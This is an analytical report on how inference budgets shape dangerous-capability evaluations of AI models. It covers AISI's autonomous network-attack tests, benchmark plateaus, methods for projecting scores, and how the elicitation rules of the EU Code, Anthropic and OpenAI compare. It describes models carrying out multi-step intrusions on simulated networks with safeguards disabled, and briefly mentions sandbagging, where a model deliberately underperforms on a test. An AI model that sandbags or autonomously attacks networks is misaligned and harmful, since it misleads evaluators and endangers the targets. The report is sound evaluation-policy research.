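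The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. An expert would need about 6 hours for those 22 steps and an estimated 14 for the whole attack, so more than half the work was in the last ten steps. Counting steps therefore makes the models look closer to finishing than they were. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps. The samples at high budgets were also small, as AISI averaged five to ten runs per model at budgets up to 100 million tokens.

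In July AISI estimated how the token budget affects a model's 80% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the strongest models on short hacking tasks, the estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million, so a budget 20 times larger made the horizon about seven times longer.

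The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI had estimated from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the earlier trend were steeper by the same proportion, the horizon would double every 2.9 months, although the 60% figure and the earlier estimate cover different periods.

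The newest results come from a harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that the designers had modelled likely threats and put the network through a security review. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

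| | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

In March, AISI's most expensive run had cost less than $60. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success cost about $50, which is within a $60 cap, but at least half of its runs would have exceeded that cap. With a $400 cap, GPT-6 Astra could have succeeded in at most five of its 11 completed runs, so a tester would have reported a success rate below 50% for a model that always succeeded when given enough time.

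According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and no security team was watching the network. So the results may overstate how well the models would do against a defended company. AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failures in this test don't establish its maximum capability.

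### Where scores level off

McFadyen and colleagues ran the widest comparison outside hacking. They gave three Anthropic models and three OpenAI models up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. The model received feedback on whether each answer was correct in only five of those runs. The table compares the score at the highest budget in each benchmark's usual range with the score at the study's cap. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

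| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Cap in the study | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

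McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, have little headroom above their usual budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro. But on TerminalBench they raised the budget by only 37%, and a gain of 1.3 points is large for such a small increase. By their plateau rule, all six models were still improving at the cap. The figure of 9.2 is rough because the gain varied considerably between models. The FrontierMath figure is also rough because they used only 12 of its problems, so each is worth about eight points.

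HealthBench is the clearest case of a score that levels off early. All six models reached a plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens. A tester who wants to know how well one run answers these medical questions can use that budget and ignore the attacker's or deployer's wealth. (Ten separate runs with a way to pick the best answer are a different matter, as the first section explained.)

For SWE-Bench Pro, the cap would matter only if the threshold were very close to the observed score. AISI's runs on simulated networks cost about $85 per 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. At that rate, the study's cap of 30 million tokens would cost about $25. A budget of $1 million is about 39,000 times larger, or 4.6 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase added one point, the score would rise by less than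 5 points and still not reach a threshold 20 points above the observed score.

AISI notes that METR's results also suggest the steady gains from very large budgets may not hold for all software tasks. There are exceptions, such as the long MirrorCode runs, in which models rebuilt whole programs. But raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, according to AISI. So a cap of 1 million tokens would considerably understate performance on software tasks, even if a cap of 16 million understates it only a little.

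Whether scores keep rising also varies between models on the same benchmark. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. All ten models that AISI tested on its short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at the cap. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the attack. Reporting only that "the score reached a plateau" would hide the fact that Mythos Preview was far more dangerous than Sonnet 4.5.

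### When the test itself flattens the curve

Some plateaus come from the rules of the test. In the runs without feedback, the software only confirmed that it had saved the model's answer, and the model could then submit another. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. Claude Opus 4 levelled off before the 5-million-token cap without feedback, but was still improving at the cap with it. The model, questions and cap were the same, so the plateau came from withholding feedback.

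Feedback on whether an answer is correct suits a hacking test, since an attacker can check an exploit by running it. On a difficult virology question, a score obtained with such feedback may overstate what someone without an answer key could get from the model.

The scoring rule can also make extra budget look more useful than it is. McFadyen and colleagues gave a run credit for its best answer, even if the model later replaced it, so the score can never fall as the budget grows. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then submitted a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't drop, because models that found a correct fix kept it.

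A stopping rule can flatten the curve too. In this study, a run ended when a second model judged three answers in a row equivalent. That rule ended at least 99.5% of the HealthBench runs and 98.1% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam without feedback. Few of these runs came near their caps of 10 million and 5 million tokens. The HealthBench plateau is good evidence that the models ran out of new answers in this set-up, but much weaker evidence that scores would level off if the set-up made them use the remaining tokens well, such as by looking up medical studies.

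Limits on turns are easier to overlook. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate at 473,000 to 16 million tokens. If a tester kept the 50-turn limit and raised the token cap from 1 million to 30 million, the typical run would still stop at around 473,000 tokens, and the score would hardly change. The tester might then wrongly conclude that the model's performance had levelled off.

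Readers often can't check for this. McFadyen and colleagues found that, of 61 published sources on these benchmarks, 69% gave no token limit and 93% gave no turn limit. Verma's advice to report the share of runs that hit the cap should extend to turn limits and timeouts. If most runs ended at one of those, the test's limits caused the plateau.

### What a test at an attacker's budget would cost

The highest of these budgets are still far below what a well-funded attacker could spend. The €1 million in the EU's Code of Practice is more than ten thousand times the cost of AISI's most expensive run in March, or about 14 doublings. It is about 11 doublings above GPT-6 Astra's median of $429 on Zero Energy.

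A tester can't close the gap by running the whole test at the attacker's budget. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, the test has 500 runs:

| Spending per run | Cost of 500 runs |
|---|---|
| $10 (AISI's average in March) | $5,000 |
| $429 (GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy) | $214,500 |
| $10,000 | $5 million |
| $1 million | $500 million |
| $10 million | $5 billion |

The sum in the last row is on the scale of the US Department of Defense's annual cyber budget, which is too much to spend on a test. These sums are upper limits, since a run that succeeds early costs less. A tester could also save money by trying only the most important tasks. But after five failures in a row on a task, the model's true chance of success could still be as high as 45% (at the 95% confidence level).

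The time available limits how much an attacker can spend on a single run. Dividing the median cost by the median time on Zero Energy gives about $10 an hour for GPT-6 Astra and $11 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, one run would take more than ten years to cost $1 million. A crime syndicate with four months could spend only about $30,000 on one run, so it would need more than 30 parallel runs to spend $1 million.

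This makes the tester's problem somewhat easier. For that syndicate, the tester needs to know what one run can do with $30,000 and how much about 33 such runs would add. Reaching $30,000 from GPT-6 Astra's $429 takes about six doublings, instead of the 11 needed to reach $1 million. The calculation wouldn't hold for a model that hands work to many assistants. Working continuously at $10 an hour each, 64 agents would spend $1 million in about nine weeks.

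Running cheaper models could also show how scores on a test change at very high budgets. The Decoder reports that 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated networks cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the DeepSeek price, 500 runs of 10 billion tokens each would cost about $60,000. If DeepSeek's scores were still rising at that budget, an early plateau in a stronger model would look suspicious. A plateau in DeepSeek's scores would be less informative, because newer and stronger models generally make better use of extra tokens.

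### Projecting one run to a larger budget

A tester who can't match the attacker's inference budget has to project from smaller ones. In July, AISI still listed whether low-budget runs can predict high-budget ones as an open question, and said it was developing methods for this. AISI's March post gives an illustrative example in which a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If the attacker could use 500 million tokens, the tester would have to project the success rate at that budget from results like these.

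The simplest projection extends the straight line from the first section. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is 4.64 doublings, so each adds 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points. Another tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings:

30 + 5.4 × 3.32 ≈ 48%

This line reaches 0% at about 1 million tokens and 100% at about 410 billion. It may be a good approximation between those points, and AISI's hacking results followed such a line over the budgets it tested.

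Another common choice is an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears an upper limit *L*:

score = *L* / (1 + e^−(*c* + *d* × log₁₀(budget)))

The tester chooses *c* and *d* to fit the measured scores. With only two measurements, any limit above 30% gives a perfect fit, so the tester has to assume a limit. The table shows the projected scores at other budgets for three curves through the same two points.

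| Projection | Score at 10 million tokens | Score at 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 17.5% | 48% |
| S-curve with a limit of 100% | 13% | 66% |
| S-curve with a limit of 40% | 16% | 39% |

A projection with an upper limit can be higher than one without. The S-curve with a limit of 100% is still on its steep part at 50 million tokens, so it climbs faster than the straight line. If the capability threshold were 50%, this curve would put the model well above the threshold, while the other two would put it below.

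An extra measurement at 10 million tokens would help only a little in choosing between the three predictions. They are within 5 points of one another there, and with 500 runs the measured score could easily be off by 3 points by chance. At 500 million tokens the predictions are 27 points apart, so measurements at high budgets are much more useful than extra ones in the middle of the range.

The tester can also estimate the budget from the length of the task. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each of 289 hacking and software tasks with the time the task would take a person. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. By that guide, a 50-million-token cap is generous for an hour-long task, but failure on a week-long task at the same cap is almost no evidence about the model's ability.

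AISI's two time horizons can be projected in the same way. If the horizon keeps growing at the rate it did between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, then

horizon ≈ 14 hours × (budget / 50 million)^0.65

At 500 million tokens this gives about 62 hours. That is a rough guess, since it depends on two estimates. The comparison of task lengths also leaves out tasks that no model had solved, which may need far more tokens than their length suggests.

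A projection for one model can soon stop reflecting what attackers can do. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 had the full 59% gain that Folkerts and colleagues found on The Last Ones, from 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens to about 15.6 at 100 million. If each further tenfold increase in tokens added the same number of steps, the model would complete all 32 at roughly 70 billion tokens, or about $57,000 at the price AISI paid. Even that is probably too low, because the last steps are the longest. About two months after Opus 4.6 came out, Mythos Preview completed the attack with no more than 100 million tokens. The projection for Opus 4.6 may have been sound, but by then an attacker with access to Mythos Preview would not have needed $57,000.

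### Projecting from repeated runs

An attacker with 500 million tokens could also make ten separate runs of 50 million each. If every run has an independent 30% chance of success on every task, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

That is about twice the 48% the straight line gives for the same number of tokens. But a model could also average 30% by solving the same 30 tasks out of 100 every time and never solving the other 70. Its total would then stay at 30% after ten runs or a thousand.

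To handle both cases, the tester needs a separate chance of success *p*ᵢ for each task. The expected share of tasks solved at least once in *k* runs is

1 − average of (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ

Here are four ways to get the same average of 30% from a single run:

| Chance of success in one run | Solved at least once in 5 runs | Solved at least once in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 83% | 97% |
| 90% on 20 tasks, 30% on 40, zero on 40 | 53% | 59% |
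| 60% on 50 tasks, zero on 50 | 49% | 50% |
| 100% on 30 tasks, zero on 70 | 30% | 30% |

AISI and McFadyen et al. already run each task five times, and those runs can help tell these cases apart. If the five runs together solve 83% of the tasks, the first row is plausible. If they solve only 30%, more runs of the same kind will probably add little. The average score alone doesn't show which case applies, so testers should publish the results for each task.

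Results from real runs are much closer to the lower rows. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, ten runs of 1 million tokens each solved 65.3% of FrontierMath problems. Their other figures imply that a single run of that size solved about 51%. If every problem had the same chance of being solved in each run, ten runs would have solved 99.9%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a single run with a tenth of the tokens must have scored between 30% and 42%, so the same assumption predicts at least 97% for ten runs. The ten runs actually solved 60.6%. Differences between the six models explain some of the shortfall, but most of it probably comes from questions that a model gets wrong nearly every time.

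An older result shows the same error over many more attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, the small model's score rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. If the model had been equally likely to solve every problem, it would have reached 98.44% after about 240 attempts. It took longer because the model solved the easier problems early and had much lower chances of solving the rest.

The opposite error is to assume that a model has no chance of solving a problem it failed in every test run. An attacker who can make far more runs than the tester may still solve it, as with the criminal group's 1,000 attempts. For such an attacker, the projection depends mostly on tasks the model never solved in testing.

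McFadyen and colleagues also found that, on all five benchmarks, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting a budget across ten runs. This trend is weak because it rests on only six models, but it suggests that projections for new models should rely more on longer runs. Curves from older models may not apply to newer models, because these can often solve tasks that their predecessors could not solve at any budget tested.

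### Testing a projection before using it

A tester can check a projection using only existing data. In AISI's illustration, the tester wants to project tenfold, from 50 million tokens to 500 million. The tester could first take only the part of each run up to 5 million tokens, project to 50 million and compare the result with the measured 30%. If the projection gave 18%, the tester would have good reason to distrust the projection to 500 million, or at least to add a margin of 12 points or more. The check can still miss a bend in the curve after 50 million tokens.

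For a budget of 500 million tokens, the tester may not need a projection. At ten times the costs AISI reported in March, each run would cost about $100 on average, and 500 runs would cost about $50,000. That is expensive for a single test, but a government institute or a large developer could afford it. With that many runs, the tester could easily distinguish a score of 39% from one of 66%.

At €1 million the three projections differ much more. Even at $1.20 per million tokens, that sum buys more than the 410 billion tokens at which the straight line reaches 100%. The S-curve with a limit of 100% predicts nearly the same score, while the one with a limit of 40% stays at 40%. Unless scores visibly level off at budgets the tester can afford, a claim that the model would stay below 50% for this attacker depends almost entirely on the upper limit the tester assumed.

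## What safety frameworks say about elicitation and attacker resources

A claim about an attacker with €1 million depends on who the tester thinks the attacker is and on how the tester projects from smaller budgets. A safety framework could settle both questions before anyone sees a result. The EU, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published rules or policies that refer to attackers' abilities, and some mention inference compute, but none gives a figure for how much inference a test must allow. The few sums of money they contain serve other purposes, such as defining severe harm or describing the attackers that security measures must stop.

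### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Google and Microsoft have therefore accepted the Code's testing duties for their most advanced models, whatever their own frameworks contain.

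*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, and the first technique it lists is "adapting test-time compute". At a minimum, testers must match "the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk, which makes the attacker the reference actor. They must also match the way people are expected to use the model, for instance by giving it equivalent tools, which makes the deployer a reference actor too.

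Another provision of the Code entitles testing teams to "adequate compute budgets", which must allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The Code gives a figure for time, at least 20 business days for most tests, but none for compute. That much time doesn't by itself imply a large budget. One agent running around the clock for four weeks would cost about $6,700 at the $10 an hour that GPT-6 Astra cost on AISI's hardest network. The Code describes an attacker with €1 million, but only in its rules on protecting model weights.

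The reporting duties may matter more in practice. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, requires each signatory to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining how it elicited the model and what resources its testers had. The signatory must also add a safety margin for uncertainties such as incomplete elicitation, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold.

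A developer could use that last requirement to state a budget. Suppose it writes that its case no longer holds if attackers can afford more than 100 billion tokens, because its reference actor has $100,000 and tokens cost $1 per million. If the price falls to 50 cents, the same attacker can buy 200 billion tokens. That condition is then met, so a signatory has to update its report. It also has to do so if the model's capabilities change materially, for example through an "increase in inference compute". If a developer makes such a change deliberately, as Google might with a new Deep Think mode, it has to finish the update before releasing the change.

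One exemption could weaken these duties by letting a signatory skip independent outside testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed the full process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. But two models can score the same at a low budget and very differently at a high one. If both score 40% at 2 million tokens, and the old model gains 2 points each time the budget doubles while the new one gains 6, they will score 50% and 70% at 64 million. AISI found that newer models gained more from higher caps on its hacking tasks. The exemption also requires that the developer know of no differences that would materially increase the risk. That would stop a developer from relying on the equal scores if it had measured both curves, but it might not notice the problem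 if it had tested each model at only one budget.

### Two readings of one clause

The duty to match misuse actors' "elicitation capabilities" could cover only their skill and tools, or their money as well.

Suppose the risk is that a criminal group breaks into a well-defended company network. The group has ten professionals, the usual hacking tools and $500,000 for inference. The developer assigns ten equally skilled professionals to the test. They use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, give it the same tools and write the best supporting software they can. They run the model 20 times, with inference capped at $500 per run, and it never gets in.

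On the first reading, the developer has met its obligation, because its testers are as skilled as the criminals and have the same tools. It can therefore report that it fully elicited the model and that the model failed.

On the second reading, the test falls far short. It cost at most $10,000, and the group can afford 1,000 such runs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of success, the developer had an 82% chance of seeing 20 failures in a row, but the group would break in about ten times on average. The group could also spend $5,000 on each of 100 runs, and a test capped at $500 per run provides no direct evidence about runs that long. On AISI's hardest network, a cap of $400 would have turned most of GPT-6 Astra's successes into failures.

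Folkerts and colleagues found that a larger inference budget helps even an unskilled user, so a tester's skill can't make up for a small budget. An expert tester with a small budget may therefore get less out of a model than a mediocre attacker with a large one.

The text offers some support for the first reading. "Capabilities" usually means abilities rather than wealth, and the examples Samwald and colleagues give for the duty to match expected use are supporting software and tools. They also put a figure on an attacker's budget in the security rules, so they could have done the same for elicitation. And the Code requires effort in proportion to the risk, which a developer could cite against spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on one test.

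The second reading is better supported. The Code lists test-time compute as a means of elicitation, and an attacker's ability to use more of it depends mostly on money. The Code also defines elicitation as work that helps measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", and an attacker with $500,000 can likely attain more than one with $10,000. Its introduction tells signatories to consider the computing resources available at inference, and to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. The first reading serves that aim badly because it ignores most of what an attacker would do. Still, a developer could defend it in good faith unless the AI Office issues guidance against it.

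Even on the second reading, matching the attacker doesn't establish a ceiling. If the developer spends the full $500,000 on 1,000 runs and they all fail, it has in effect seen one criminal campaign fail, which would happen half the time if such campaigns had a 50% success rate. Repeating the whole campaign five times would cost $2.5 million, and five failures would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. The developer would learn more by looking at how far the runs got. The group's chances are probably poor if none of the 1,000 runs passed the second of ten steps, and probably good if 30 reached the ninth.

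### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, one of the first frameworks of this kind, in September 2023. According to the changelog in version 3.4 (2026), the original policy called for Anthropic to use "1% of compute for elicitation" and keep a sixfold buffer between its models and the capability thresholds.

The changelog does not specify what the 1% was a share of. If it was training compute, the rule would have required $1 million of elicitation for a model that cost $100 million to train, which equals the whole budget of RAND's crime syndicate. But the rule would have tied the test's budget to the developer's spending instead of the attacker's. It would have required only $50,000 of elicitation for a model that cost $5 million to train, even if the same syndicate could use that model for the same attack.

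In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both numbers with general requirements, including one to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, contains the fullest wording. To conclude that a model was below a threshold, Anthropic had to show that its researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". Otherwise, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

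The word "extrapolate" in that clause meant that Anthropic did not have to spend what an attacker would spend, only enough to project from its own results to the attacker's. That is sensible, since a full test at an attacker's budget can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But the clause sets no limit on how far the projection may reach. In the earlier illustration, projections from the same two measurements ranged from 39% to 66%, so a tester who chose the lowest curve could have complied with the clause and still badly underestimated the model.

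The clause also lists supporting software, fine-tuning and expert prompting among the resources a realistic attacker would have. It does not list inference compute, although "such as" shows that the list is not exhaustive. Anthropic retested a model after either a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute", which measures improvements equivalent to more training, or six months of progress in elicitation. A sharp rise in what attackers could spend on inference would not have counted towards the first trigger, so new tests would at best have waited for the second.

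In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The contents page of version 3.0 (2026) no longer lists a section on capability assessment, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has no rule on elicitation. Instead, Anthropic promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and to explain its reasoning. Anthropic has also signed the EU Code, which still requires its elicitation to match that of misuse actors.

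The numbers in the new version that bear on budgets are in its threshold definitions. The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons concerns what a "well-resourced team" could do with the model that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote describes such a team as having, for example, millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top programmes. Its resources fall between those of RAND's crime syndicate and those of a standard operation by a leading state. This is the most specific description of a misuse actor in any of these documents, although it doesn't specify how much of the money would go to inference rather than laboratories and staff. The objection that a rich attacker could hire experts instead has less force here, because the threshold covers expertise that is hard to recruit.

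The threshold for automated AI research comes even closer to setting a budget. A model can reach it in one of two ways, and one is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, a model that could do their work for up to $5 billion a year would count.

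This is a cap based on a deployer's spending, set at five times the wage bill. It gives some warning, because a model that costs five times as much as the staff is not yet worth using in their place. If the price of a given ability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, the warning would last about 8 to 12 months. Anthropic would still have to decide how to test for such a capability, since nobody can spend $4 billion on an evaluation.

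### OpenAI's lower bound

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the attacker more directly than Anthropic's current policy does. Its tests are meant to approximate the full capability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get from the model. OpenAI commits to testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software and the "highest-capability tier of system settings". If it plans to release the weights, it also commits to fine-tuning the model, since attackers could then fine-tune it too.

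The highest setting would normally include the longest reasoning the product offers. But the developer chose that limit for its customers, and an attacker can exceed it by making a thousand attempts or building software that keeps the model working for weeks. OpenAI's thresholds don't specify how much an attacker can spend. In biology, the High level concerns help for "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, and one form of the Critical level concerns help for an expert. These terms describe skill, and a novice's budget could be $500 or $5 million.

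For AI self-improvement, OpenAI compares a model's effect with that of giving each of its researchers a capable assistant, so the relevant budget is what OpenAI itself spends. Researchers who spend $23,000 a day on coding agents are a better guide to that budget than an adversary with limited funds.

OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. It first runs automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance. If the model stays below those scores, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. That conclusion treats a lower bound as an upper bound, unless the warning scores are low enough to allow for what the tests missed.

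The necessary size of that margin depends on how quickly scores rise with the inference budget. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60% and OpenAI sets its warning score at 50%. If each doubling of the budget adds 5 points, the margin allows for an attacker who spends up to four times as much as the tester. If each tenfold increase adds 1 point, as on the software-repair benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the same margin allows for any realistic attacker. A margin chosen without measuring this rate might therefore be too small or needlessly large.

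OpenAI's framework has a stricter rule for sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI plans to find a way to elicit its real ability or to use "a conservative upper bound". The framework has no such rule for a test that was too short, although this can have the same effect on the score.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It repeats the statement about the lower bound but omits the adversary from the passage on testing. This omission does not mean that OpenAI has abandoned the earlier standard, since OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach on the day it published the new document. But the new document is also the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU Code, and someone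 who read only that summary would not learn which attacker the tests are supposed to match.

The new document does commit OpenAI to safety margins, and explains that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) applied this reasoning to Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, and announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. In biology, OpenAI concluded in September that four missed marks were enough for it not to treat Astra as Critical. Both conclusions may be right, because the evidence was different. But neither the framework nor the results show how much inference a model must fail with before OpenAI considers a capability ruled out.

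The table compares the provisions on testing in the five documents, with figures from elsewhere in a document marked as such.

| | Reference actor | Inference compute | Figure for the budget | Result as a lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (2025) | Relevant misuse actors and expected users | Yes | None; 20 business days for time | Not in those words, but requires a margin for incomplete elicitation |
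| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | "Realistic attackers" | Not listed | None | Partly; requires headroom for later improvements |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Only in the thresholds | No | None; "millions of dollars" and a factor of five in the thresholds | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | The adversary in its threat model | Indirectly, through the highest settings | None | Yes |
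| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | None | No | None | Yes |

### What developers disclose

Developers can run larger tests than their frameworks require, so the wording alone doesn't show how thorough they are. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compares what eight companies had reported by 2025 about the elicitation of their leading models. Three had published some information about attempts or run lengths:

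| Model | Reported use of inference compute |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 attempts per question in a virology test; flexible token limits in hacking tests |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 12 attempts in hacking challenges and simulated networks; several runs per task in self-improvement tests |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of 2 hours in AI research tests |
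| Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | Nothing |

Google's figures are the most useful for judging a claim about a model's maximum capability. Each of its two set-ups for AI research totals about 32 hours, one split into many short runs and the other into fewer long ones. Without comparing set-ups like these, a tester can't tell whether a model failed because its runs were too short or too few.

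An attacker could make many more attempts than these tests allow. A model with an independent 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 5% of tests with 5 attempts, 11% of tests with 12 and 39% of tests with 50. The criminal group with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. None of the entries gives a budget in tokens or dollars, so it is also unclear how much the model could do in each attempt.

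All three companies that reported something have signed the EU Code. Of the other five, only xAI has signed any of it. The Code may not have caused this difference, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had safety frameworks of their own. The other five may also have done such testing without describing it publicly.

The system cards of 2026 give more detail about time and parallel work than about money. OpenAI's card for Astra gives the time limit for one self-improvement test and the hours and number of agents for the browser attack, but doesn't connect these figures to a particular attacker or deployer. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives no token or dollar budget for its safety tests. Outside testers have disclosed more about money. AISI, for example, reported its median costs per run.

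Missing figures in a public document don't prove a breach of the Code. Signatories send the detailed report to the AI Office and have to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore know the budgets that the public would need to interpret the test results. Developers also have a fair reason to withhold some figures, because publishing that a model found a working attack for $50,000 would tell criminals how much to budget. That reason is much weaker for tests the model failed, which are the ones used to support ceiling claims.

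### The case for flexible wording

Developers have good reasons not to write a token cap into a framework. When Anthropic dropped its 1% rule, it explained that specific methods may become outdated as research advances. It also argued that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

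AISI's experience supports this. If a framework had set the test budget at AISI's old cap of 2.5 million tokens per hacking attempt, a developer could have claimed full compliance after testing with too few tokens.

Rigid rules can also make tests worse. Anthropic's first policy required new tests every three months, and the company found that its teams were putting frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. According to Anthropic (2026), the last round before the 2024 revision was three days late because the testers used the time to improve their elicitation. The delay technically violated the policy but probably led to a better result.

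But the same review shows a drawback of vaguer rules. Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best one. It counted this as a case where it had fallen short of the letter of its policy, and began to track such gaps. Anthropic saw little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models. However, it could identify the failure only because the policy was specific enough to violate, and version 3.4 has no rule on elicitation that a similar test would break.

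Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, warning that one company's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It suggests that independent bodies or governments should judge whether each developer's case is adequate. That could work well if reviewers see the inference budgets used in testing. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed that an outside group with good access can disagree with a developer on an important point.

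The argument for flexibility also applies more to some numbers than to others. Token caps and elicitation techniques go out of date quickly. The chairs who drafted the Code recommend regular reviews, for example every two years, in a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's copy. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, the tokens for a given attack would become 25 to 100 times cheaper between reviews. An attacker's budget in money changes much more slowly. Lenstra and Verheul assumed it would double every ten years, which is a rise of about 15% in two years.

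The Code's security rules set a budget of €1 million for an attack by a criminal group, and the drafters evidently expected that figure to stay useful until the next review. A framework could likewise specify the attacker and the budget, and let the tester choose how many tokens and which prompts and tools to use. Anthropic's policy partly does this in a footnote about a team with millions of dollars, but it doesn't require a test to spend that amount or project its results to that amount.

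## Competing rules for choosing the cap

If a framework specifies an attacker and a sum of money, the tester can set the cap at what that attacker could spend. Testers could instead use a conventional sum, raise the budget until performance stops improving, or choose the budget with the lowest cost per success. These four rules can lead to very different verdicts on the same model.

### One model, four verdicts

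Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into a simulated company network. The developer will add safeguards if a criminal group with $64,000 to spend on inference would have at least a 40% chance of getting into a similar company. A failed run alerts the company, which closes the way in, so the group gets only one run per company. The model divides its work among ten assistants and uses about $100 of inference an hour.

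With $125 per run, the model succeeds 2% of the time. Each doubling of the budget adds 5 percentage points until the success rate reaches 62% at $512,000, and more money adds nothing after that.

| Rule | Cap per run | Success rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional sum | $125 | 2% | No safeguards needed |
| Lowest cost per success | $250 | 7% | No safeguards needed |
| Spend until the curve is flat | $1,024,000 | 62% | Safeguards needed |
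| The criminal group's budget | $64,000 | 47% | Safeguards needed |

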